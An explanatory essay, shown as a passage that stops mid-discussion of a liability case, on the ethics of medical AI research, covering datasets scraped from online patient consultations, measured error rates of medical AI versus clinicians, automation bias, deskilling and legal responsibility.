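# The Ethics of Medical AI Research: Stopping Work over Harmful Errors, and Using Patients' Public Conversations

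## What does this research do, and what ethical questions does it raise?

Medical AI research is the building and testing of AI systems for diagnosis, advice or treatment, before or outside their routine use on patients. Some of it uses consultation data, which are written exchanges between patients and doctors that researchers copy from public medical websites. This work raises two ethical questions. The first is whether researchers should stop developing these systems because they may give advice that injures people. The second is whether researchers should use the conversations, since the patients wrote to get help with an illness and did not set out to supply research material.

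*DialMed* (He, Han and colleagues, 2022), a paper from China, describes a dataset of 11,996 online consultations and a program that reads such a conversation and recommends drugs. Both disputes come up in the eight-sentence ethics statement at the end. An ethics statement is the section of a research paper that reports its ethical issues and how the researchers handled them.

The team collected the conversations publicly from the consultation website Chunyu and processed personal information such as usernames. They paid the people who labeled the data 1 yuan (about $0.16) per label, which they say was for the sake of the dataset's quality. They argue that machine learning in medicine will inevitably raise ethical issues, but that this should not stop the research, because its purpose is to make machines serve people better. They cite seven earlier papers as signs of progress. The ethical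 issue they see in their own study is that the system may cause "bad cases" in practice, meaning wrong outputs that injure a patient if someone acts on them. They say doctors should be responsible for the decisions and use the machine as an assistant, which could reduce individual errors.

### How a consultation becomes a dataset

Recordings of clinic conversations would be the obvious data to use, but researchers can rarely get them. *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation* (2026) surveys medical dialogue datasets released since 2023. It includes only one public collection of real face-to-face consultations, and cites privacy, consent and licensing as the obstacles. Researchers can instead use consultation websites, where typed exchanges between patients and doctors are already published.

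Patients write to doctors on sites such as Chunyu. In one conversation that He and colleagues reproduce, a patient who had been in hospital with a bleeding duodenal ulcer complains of bloating at night and wonders whether the ulcer has come back. The patient has no time to go to hospital and asks for a prescription. The doctor asks about acid reflux and heartburn, then names three drugs. By the team's count, about 31% of online consultations involve a question about which medicine to take.

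The site puts the exchange on a public page after removing sensitive details, according to two other papers that used Chunyu's conversations, *MedDG* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) and *ReMeDi* (Yan, Pei and colleagues, 2021). Researchers then scrape the pages (copy them in bulk with a program) and clean the data. Cleaning can discard most of it. Liu and colleagues collected more than 100,000 gastroenterology consultations and kept 17,864 after removing those that were very short, very long, or contained pictures or sound.

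Annotators label what the model has to learn. For DialMed, a doctor helped the team choose 16 common diseases from the respiratory medicine, gastroenterology and dermatology departments, along with 70 related drugs. Two annotators with medical backgrounds read each conversation and marked the diagnosed disease and the recommended drugs, and a third, also with a medical background, settled disagreements. Agreement was high, at 0.884 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The team also merged different names for the same medicine, so that omeprazole tablets and enteric-coated omeprazole tablets share one label, and removed conversations in which the drugs did not suit the patient.

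To train the model, the researchers replace the drug names with a placeholder and delete everything after the recommendation. The model receives the remaining conversation and the diagnosed disease, estimates a probability for each of the 70 drugs, and recommends every drug that scores above 0.5. Training brings its choices closer to the doctor's. In the ulcer case it picked the same three drugs as the doctor, but its list differed from the doctor's in 903 of the 1,199 test conversations. In both training and testing, the standard is the advice a doctor gave through a website. Because the researchers delete the end of each conversation, the dataset doesn't record whether the patient took the drugs or got better.

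Finally the team puts the data and the code online for other researchers to download.

He and colleagues compare DialMed with 14 other medical dialogue datasets, which range from 527 conversations to more than three million. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2020) present the largest in *MedDialog* and trained models on it to write the doctor's replies. Its Chinese conversations come from the site Haodf and its English ones from iCliniq and HealthCareMagic, according to an earlier preprint from the same project by He, Chen and colleagues (2020), also titled *MedDialog*. One of the sample consultations in that preprint is from a parent worried about a baby's sore eyes, so a conversation may describe the health of someone other than the person who wrote it.

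| Dataset | Source of the conversations | Conversations | Year | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedDialog | Haodf (Chinese); iCliniq and HealthCareMagic (English) | 3.4 million Chinese, 0.26 million English | 2020 | Zeng and colleagues |
| MedDG | Chunyu, gastroenterology only | 17,864 | 2020 | Liu and colleagues |
| ReMeDi | Chunyu, 40 medical fields | 96,965, of which 1,557 have detailed labels | 2021 | Yan and colleagues |
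| DialMed | Chunyu, three departments | 11,996 | 2022 | He and colleagues |

Labelling explains much of the difference in size. MedDialog has no labels, so its makers could take whatever conversations the sites held. For MedDG, people labelled 1,000 conversations and a program labelled the rest. DialMed is the smallest of the four because human annotators went through all of it.

These collections are still in circulation. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) lists MedDialog, MedDG and ReMeDi among the public datasets of patient-clinician conversation. Researchers who test medical AI have become less enthusiastic about them. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) accept that MedDialog and MedDG support training but call such corpora "opportunistic collections" of uneven quality, with weak labels for the right answer. The English part of MedDialog dates back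 to 2008, so a question that someone typed to a doctor that year may still be in a training file.

### What has changed since 2022

The system that He and colleagues had in mind would follow an online consultation and suggest drugs to the doctor. But much medical advice from AI now goes straight to the patient. General language models, trained on text of every kind, answer health questions from anyone who asks. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and that healthcare accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages.

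OpenAI drew some of the report's findings from its users' anonymized messages. Questions to chatbots have become research data, much as questions to doctors did, and researchers outside the companies want to study them too. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) started with two public archives of chatbot conversations, WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and used a language model to filter out anything that was not a real request for health information. The resulting dataset, HealthChat-11K, contains about 11,000 conversations across 21 medical specialties, with no doctor taking part. The team cautions that people probably hold back when they know their words will enter a public dataset, so the conversations may not match what users type when they think nobody else will read it.

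For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their entire chat histories in return for payment. An ethics review board, which approves research on people before it starts, had cleared the study. The researchers classed 15,555 of the 202,590 donated conversations, a little under 8%, as being about health.

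That count may understate how much health information the donated histories contain. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched most of the same histories for personal health details, whatever the conversation's subject, and found them in 21% of 179,057 conversations. The two teams used different definitions and different models to classify conversations, so the gap is only suggestive, but it would make sense if people often mention an illness while asking about something else.

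A company that runs a chatbot can do this research on a larger scale without recruiting anyone. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from a single month. The conversations had been de-identified, meaning that details that point to a person had been removed or masked. Studying conversations and training a model on them are separate uses, and a company may allow itself one but not the other. Microsoft, for example, says it will not train its models on data from Copilot Health, the dedicated service it launched in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

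Researchers still collect conversations between patients and doctors from the open web. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) began with about 1.8 million posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer questions, and released 2,437 threads in which a professional had answered every question. *MedRedFlag* (2026) contains more than 1,100 patient questions from the same forum, taken from an older collection of 51,000. The purpose has shifted since DialMed. Munnangi and Savage did not build a medical system, but used the threads to find out where GPT-5 and four other general models go wrong. Patients' posts are now used to find harmful errors as well as to build the systems that make them, and an argument against using the posts has to address both uses.

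### Research, supervised trial and deployment

"Stopping medical AI" could mean stopping very different activities, and the case for stopping differs for each.

DialMed is research on stored data. The consultations were over before the team copied them, and nobody in the study took a drug because the model suggested it, so a wrong answer only lowered a score. At this stage, the people with something at stake are the patients who wrote the posts, since copying and releasing their words can affect them even if nobody builds a product. Stopping the research now would prevent injuries only indirectly, by keeping later systems from being built. It would also delay or prevent any benefit the work could bring to patients.

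A supervised trial is research that puts the system in front of living people under a written plan. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 consenting users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot that asks about symptoms and offers possible explanations. The researchers did not pass these explanations to the participants' own doctors, and they report that the explanations did not affect anyone's treatment plan. But participants saw the explanations, and a worried or falsely reassured person can act without a doctor, so harmful errors are possible in a trial. The researchers know who is taking part, can watch what happens, and can halt the trial if it goes badly.

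Deployment is the use of a system in real care, where its output can affect a patient. ChatGPT is deployed in this sense whenever someone decides to take a drug or put off a hospital visit because of its answer. Errors in deployment can reach millions of people. There is no list of participants, and often no doctor learns of the outcome. Stopping at this stage also does more immediate harm, because people already rely on the system.

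The stages do not always happen in that order. ChatGPT had been answering health questions from the public for about three years when Roy Chowdhury and Garimella began recruiting users to measure how safe the answers were. A stage can also be skipped. Once a team has released its data and code, as the DialMed team did, someone outside the team can build a product from them without running the trial.

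The DialMed statement moves between these stages. It defends research, but the harm it is concerned about arises in practical use. This raises several questions. How often do medical AI systems make harmful errors, and is it fair to compare them with a good doctor, an ordinary one or none at all? If a doctor makes the final decision, does the doctor catch the system's mistakes? Does a danger that appears in deployment justify stopping work on stored data, or only a pause in particular trials and products until a stated condition is met? Medical research has been halted before, under rules that may or may not fit software.

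The sentences about data leave as many questions open. Patients who post on a public page may not have agreed to let researchers use their posts, and removing their usernames may not conceal who they are. What does the law require of the people who copy the posts? And are one sentence about collection and another about pay enough to show whether the team treated the patients and the annotators fairly?

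## How often do medical AI systems make harmful errors, and compared with what?

He and colleagues tested their model on 1,199 conversations and sorted its 903 mismatches with the doctors into five types. The model is long out of date, but its errors show that an answer can be wrong on a test without being likely to injure anyone.

| What the model recommended | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Exactly the doctor's drugs | 296 |
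| All of the doctor's drugs, plus others | 182 |
| Some of the doctor's drugs and nothing else | 58 |
| Some of the doctor's drugs, plus others | 299 |
| Only drugs the doctor did not choose | 299 |
| Nothing | 65 |

The model failed three times out of four when judged against the doctor's choice. The team attributes most of the wrong drugs to the model's failure to tell apart medicines with similar effects. If the doctor chose one drug that reduces stomach acid and the model chose another, for example, that counts as an error, though either drug might have helped. The doctor may also have been wrong. Doctors on the site could not examine the patient, and if the annotators missed a bad prescription, it would stay in the data as the correct answer and a model that copied it would be marked correct.

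The size of a mismatch also doesn't show how dangerous it is. In 182 conversations, the model named every drug the doctor named and added at least one more. Even a single extra drug could be one the patient is allergic to. Naming no drug can't cause a drug reaction, but it could harm a patient who needed treatment and had nobody else to ask.

### From a wrong output to an injury

A wrong output injures someone only if several things happen in turn. The output has to be dangerous for that patient, and not merely different from what a doctor would say. Somebody has to act on it. Then the patient has to come to harm, which often doesn't happen, because the illness clears up by itself or someone notices the mistake in time. For each consultation, then:

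chance of injury = chance of a harmful output × chance that someone acts on it × chance that acting on it injures the patient

The DialMed test measured none of the three. A study from Kenya comes closer. Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. The clinics' record system includes AI Consult, a tool that sends the clinician's de-identified notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 consultations from summer 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool.

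The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the consultations, or 7.8%. In 67 of those 115 (58%), or about 4.6% of all consultations, the clinician adopted the advice at least in part in the final notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result.

Zero injuries out of 67 is weak reassurance, however, because even if the follow-up would have caught every injury, the true chance of injury at that last step could be as high as 4%, or about 2 injuries per 1,000 consultations. The 7.8% is uncertain too. The panel rated 37 of the 115 cases as major concerns, and 10 of those ratings came from a single reviewer. When the team re-examined them, many turned out to be judgement calls, and in most the AI had endorsed a questionable test or treatment already in the clinician's notes.

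Two of the three factors depend on people and circumstances as well as on the model, so the same model can be fairly safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Interpreting the trials of the last two years therefore means taking their settings into account.

### Trials with clinicians

The largest trial was in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, a computed risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan in the AI group, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

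Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In each group, about 15 per 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This rate is the trial's closest measure of harmful errors, although some of these tumours will have grown only after the scan.

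The researchers set out to show that AI screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they did. ecancer reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial's margin of uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish a reduction. It does give good evidence that this system, used this way, found more cancers at screening without raising more false alarms.

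Mammography suits this kind of trial because researchers can check each reading against whether the woman is diagnosed with cancer within two years. They can rarely check diagnoses in general practice this way. A patient with a cough, for example, usually recovers whether or not the diagnosis was right.

Penda tested AI Consult under those conditions in early 2025, giving a redesigned version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. This version runs in the background and interrupts with a red alert when it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits. The study had 108 physicians rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without telling them which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those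 without it. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

The benefit may be smaller than the study suggests. OpenAI funded the study, supplied several of its authors and selected the physicians who did the rating. Those physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the gain may be better record-keeping. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60% of patients never answered the call.

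A randomized trial followed within weeks, with patients' outcomes as its main measure and, this time, no authors from OpenAI. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The researchers followed the patients for 14 days, and experts judged whether treatment had failed. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

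In the raw figures, the AI group did slightly worse, but the clinics contributed very unequal numbers to each group. One had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate that the tool's true effect is between 13 fewer failures and 1 extra failure per 1,000 patients. As in the earlier study, reviewers thought the notes were better with AI. Clinicians who had it were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

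In both Penda studies, the notes improved but patients' outcomes did not measurably change. The studies may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Another possible explanation is that most of the errors reviewers mark do not injure anyone, at least within two weeks. If so, an AI could prevent many such errors, or introduce some, with little effect on the number of injuries.

### Chatbots without a clinician

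AI Consult gives its advice to a clinician, whereas someone who asks a chatbot at home has to describe the illness, judge the answer and decide what to do without a clinician's help.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

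When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well as these users at choosing what to do, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

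Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and participants often failed to pick out the right one. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

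The participants were acting out an illness, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may be better at asking for the missing details, but the study suggests that test scores are weak evidence of this. Scores on medical exam questions barely predicted how people fared with a model, and simulated patients did better than the real participants.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. A month later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York published a safety evaluation of it, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the first independent one. They wrote 60 cases, and three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was. The researchers then presented each case to the chatbot under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses.

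The chatbot did well on moderately urgent cases but badly on the most and least urgent ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) reports that the chatbot treated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes. But according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. It gave the same advice to patients whose breathing was about to fail.

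This finding is serious because a patient who follows such advice could die. But it is a rate of wrong outputs on invented cases, and a wrong output is only the first step toward patient harm. Because each case appears 16 times, a few difficult ones could account for much of the 52%. The figure also does not measure how often a telephone nurse, or a patient deciding alone, would have underestimated the same emergencies.

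### How often do clinicians get it wrong?

Error rates for AI mean little without the error rate of the care patients would otherwise receive. In the control group of the Swedish breast-screening trial, about 26% of cancers were found only after two radiologists had cleared the scan.

For general practice, the Penda safety review compares AI with clinicians directly. The panel that found harmful advice in 7.8% of the AI's responses also found safety concerns in 37% of the notes that clinicians had written before they consulted it. In 9% of consultations, the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. The most common problem in both the notes and the AI's responses was an unsuitable drug. However, the comparison was uneven because the AI had the clinician's notes to work from and the reviewers knew who had written each text.

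Estimates of human error also vary greatly with the definition. In the safety review, physicians judged the diagnosis incorrect in 120 of the 1,469 notes, or about 8%. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI, in the same network and only months later. The gap is probably due to the later study's broader measure, under which missing a second condition, such as anaemia in a patient who came in with a cough, could also count as an error. If one counts only treatments that failed within two weeks, the rate in the trial's control group was 2%.

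Even with one definition, doctors disagree about what an error is. Korom and colleagues had two physicians rate 1,387 of the visits separately. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors. The DialMed annotators, who only had to mark which disease and drugs the doctor had named, scored 0.884 on a similar scale. Raters agree far more easily on what a doctor prescribed than on whether the prescription was right. This disagreement makes the 35% figure hard to rely on, but it does not invalidate the difference between the two groups of clinicians, since the raters did not know who had the tool.

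These numbers come from one urban network with unusually good records and regular audits, and other places may do worse. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. They also note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

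Comparing an AI with a good doctor shows whether it could replace that doctor. Finding out whether it would leave patients better off requires comparing it with the care they would otherwise get, which is two radiologists in Sweden and a clinical officer at Penda. People at home usually have some alternative too. In the chatbot study, the control group had a search engine and did at least as well as the people using the models.

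Comparisons on written cases tend to favour the AI. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* tested models on Kenyan cases and describes a similar study in Rwanda, where models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Such results show that the models have the medical knowledge, but given the chatbot study, they cannot be used to estimate how patients would fare.

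### What the averages hide

Two systems with the same average error rate can do very different amounts of harm, depending on which cases they get wrong. ChatGPT Health's good results on moderately urgent cases would raise any overall score, even though it missed emergencies. Isaac Kohane, who studies medical computing at Harvard, told TechTarget that chatbots are "least safe at the clinical extremes" (*First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*).

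Grave errors can also be too rare for a trial to detect. During the randomized trial at Penda, 27 patients went into hospital and 6 died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. But even if the tool seriously injured 1 patient in 1,600, a trial with 4,693 patients in the AI group would have about a 5% chance of seeing no such injury. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Consumer chatbots reach far more people. If 40 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each day, as OpenAI reports, an error that injured 1 in 100,000 of them would injure 400 people a day.

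Rare benefits are just as easy to miss. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping to catch an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri says. A baby sent home with an undiagnosed heart defect might seem well two weeks later, so a trial like Penda's could miss the benefit of catching it.

A model's blind spot also affects everyone who brings it the same problem, while a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, and a colleague may notice it. *Trustworthy and ethical AI-enabled cardiovascular care* (Mooghali, Stroud and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 145 papers on AI in heart medicine and found warnings that a flawed algorithm could harm patients on a massive scale.

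In a small, harmless example from the Penda safety review, GPT-4o flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is unremarkable in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A model that does not account for altitude could make the same mistake about healthy people all over the city. But a repeated error is easier to find than a scattered one, and a single correction can fix it for everybody. Penda added Kenyan guidelines and information about local diseases to the model's instructions for the later version of its tool.

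Finally, errors can affect some groups of patients more than others, and an overall average would not show this. In DialMed, the overlap between the model's drugs and the doctor's averaged 57% in dermatology but only 32% in respiratory medicine. In the Penda safety review, harmful AI advice reached the final notes of 9% of patients aged 40 to 59, against 3% of those aged 18 to 39, though these numbers are small (13 and 25 patients).

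Some groups, such as the elderly, hardly appear in the data. The safety review included 14 patients aged 60 or over. The AI gave none of them harmful advice, but with so few patients, the true rate could still be nearly one in five. In the later trial, 1.5% of the patients were over 55. Good results at Penda therefore provide very little evidence about elderly patients, who tend to have more illnesses and take more drugs. Mooghali and colleagues found the same concern in the literature on heart disease, where a system may work less well for patients who are under-represented in its training data.

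Researchers don't always find such gaps. Gommers and colleagues report that AI improved cancer detection consistently across age groups and levels of breast density. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the patient's race and gender had no significant effect on the advice in the ChatGPT Health test, but that the odds of less urgent advice were nearly 12 times as high when the symptoms were played down. The patients most at risk from that error may be those who habitually play down their symptoms, and breaking down the results by age, race or sex would not identify them.

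## Does making doctors responsible reduce the harm?

To limit harmful errors, He and colleagues propose that doctors take responsibility for decisions and use the machine as an assistant. No doctor saw the model's list before prescribing, so they did not test this remedy.

The argument for making doctors responsible assumes that a doctor who checks the AI's output will catch mistakes before they reach the patient, and that someone will be held accountable for the mistakes that get through. Either assumption can be true without the other. A court can hold a doctor liable for an error the doctor had no real chance of noticing, and a colleague with no legal duty to the patient may notice an error.

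### What a check does to the error rate

Suppose an AI system gives a wrong output in a share e of cases. The doctor catches a share c of those errors and corrects them, but also overrides a share o of the correct outputs and puts something wrong in their place. Then:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The first term covers errors the doctor misses, and the second covers errors the doctor introduces. The numbers in this table are invented.

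| AI's error rate (e) | Errors the doctor catches (c) | Correct outputs the doctor wrongly overrides (o) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 8.8% |
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 3.16% |
| 2% | 40% | 0.5% | 1.69% |

With an AI that errs 10% of the time, a doctor who catches 60% of the errors cuts the error rate by almost half. With an AI that errs only 2% of the time, supervision can raise the rate to 3.16%. There are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a doctor who seldom overrides correct outputs can add more errors than he or she removes. Supervision lowers the error rate only if the share of outputs that are errors the doctor catches, ec, is greater than the share that are correct outputs the doctor overrides, (1 − e)o. When e and o are both 2%, the doctor would have to catch more than 98% of the errors. The doctor can also lower the error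 rate by overriding fewer correct outputs, as the last row shows.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is a serious simplification. A doctor who stops one fatal dose and makes two mildly unhelpful changes has probably saved a life, even though the error count has risen. The formula also compares supervised AI only with unsupervised AI. If the alternative is a doctor working alone, supervised AI might be an improvement even in the third row.

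Few real-world values of c are available, but the safety review at Penda's clinics in Kenya gives a rough one. Clinicians there kept the AI's harmful advice out of their final notes about 42% of the time. The worst-rated advice often endorsed the clinician's own plan, and clinicians are unlikely to catch a mistake they have just made. How much a doctor's check helps therefore depends on how carefully the doctor reads and on whether the doctor and the AI tend to make mistakes on different cases.

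### How readily doctors accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review covering aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attribute over-reliance on machines to how people allocate their attention. If that is right, c may well fall as systems improve, because a doctor who has just seen fifty correct outputs has little reason to examine the next one closely. This is why the table pairs the more accurate AI with a less vigilant doctor. Language models may add to the problem because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible.

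*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study in which Jabbour and colleagues deliberately showed clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations alongside written cases. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect. The paper also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

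Training doctors about AI does not seem to solve this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with planted errors in three cases. The group given the errors scored about 73%, and the other group scored about 85%. Part of that gap reflects the loss of good advice in three cases, so it overstates how much the bad advice misled the physicians. The trial was also small, and the physicians saw wrong advice far more often than they probably would with a good system in practice.

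AI advice is usually right, however, so its good effects have to be counted too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both good and bad effects from one web-based study. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. The difference is too small to show that the advice did harm overall, but it gives no sign that the experts could tell good advice from bad. Time pressure did not change how often they gave in to wrong advice, though it seemed to make their estimates less accurate when they did.

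*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) is more encouraging. In this randomized trial, pathologists assessed lung samples both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Accuracy fell with AI in 32 readings, including 12 in which the pathologist adopted the AI's wrong answer, but it improved in more readings than it fell. Those 12 readings are 0.2% of all assisted readings but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 10% is the better guide to how well pathologists resist bad advice, because the 0.2% also reflects how seldom the AI was wrong.

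### Loss of skill

Doctors need their own skill to catch an AI's errors, and that skill may fade if the AI does most of the work. There is evidence of this in colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations before and 22.4% after.

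The researchers did not randomize the comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The study also covers only about three months on each side, so it is unclear whether the doctors' performance would have recovered or declined further. But the doctors were experienced, and if AI caused the drop, it did so very quickly.

Doctors in training might never acquire the skill. For *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023), Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues held workshops with 31 people, including pathologists, software developers and patient representatives, about an AI system that helps detect a precursor of cancer of the oesophagus. The participants expected AI to take over the straightforward slides and leave pathologists the hardest ones. But junior pathologists learn by looking at whole slides, and some participants asked how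 juniors would learn if AI had already dealt with the easy cases.

The second row of the table shows the possible effect of such a loss. If a doctor who used to catch 60% of errors now catches 30%, the final error rate rises from 5.8% to 8.8%. Supervision still helps, but most of its benefit is gone. The same doctor will also do worse when the system is unavailable.

### Doctors with AI, and AI alone

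If a doctor's check adds safety, doctors who use an AI should do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* summarizes three randomized trials in which they did not clearly do so. In the first, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, physicians with access to GPT-4 did not perform significantly better in diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores but slowed them down, and they still did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

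In a 2026 trial, *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared having an AI give the first opinion with having it give a second opinion after the doctor's own. Doctors made better diagnoses under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but again, doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

In terms of the formula, doctors in such trials ignore or override about as many good answers as they correct bad ones. That is a reason to doubt that the doctor's check helps, but these trials use written cases, in which somebody has already collected the relevant facts. In a clinic, a doctor may notice that the patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest, or that the notes describe last year's illness. Written cases give doctors little chance to catch such errors, so the trials probably underestimate what doctors contribute.

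Some physicians think having doctors check AI will soon do more harm than good. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports on an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* by Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and others. They argue that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing, and that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. They expect AI to be ready to do at least some medical tasks alone by 2030.

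John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, replied that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which Whyte called an art. That reply concerns what medicine is, not the claim about outcomes. The Swedish and Kenyan trials are more relevant because they followed real patients. But they tested AI only alongside clinicians, so they provide no evidence that patients would do as well if the clinicians stepped back.

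They also suggest that "assistant" can mean different things. DialMed's model proposes drugs and leaves the doctor to find the mistakes, whereas the later version of Penda's tool looks for the clinician's mistakes. A clinician who has already reached a decision can compare the advice with it, which may offer some protection against automation bias. But the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first and still gave up correct answers.

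### Who is liable

Doctors will miss some errors under any arrangement, so it matters who is held responsible for those errors. A wrongful death case in Alabama shows how a contract between a developer and a clinic can affect who that is.

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Albertville for a heart evaluation. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic licensed a screening program from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report put Sampson's heart ultrasound in the normal range. His mother later testified that a nurse practitioner had in effect given him a clean bill of health. He died that October of an arrhythmia caused by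 a congenital heart condition.

His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. Bettelheim writes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The 2023 judgment, published in full on Justia as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, is more complicated than that.

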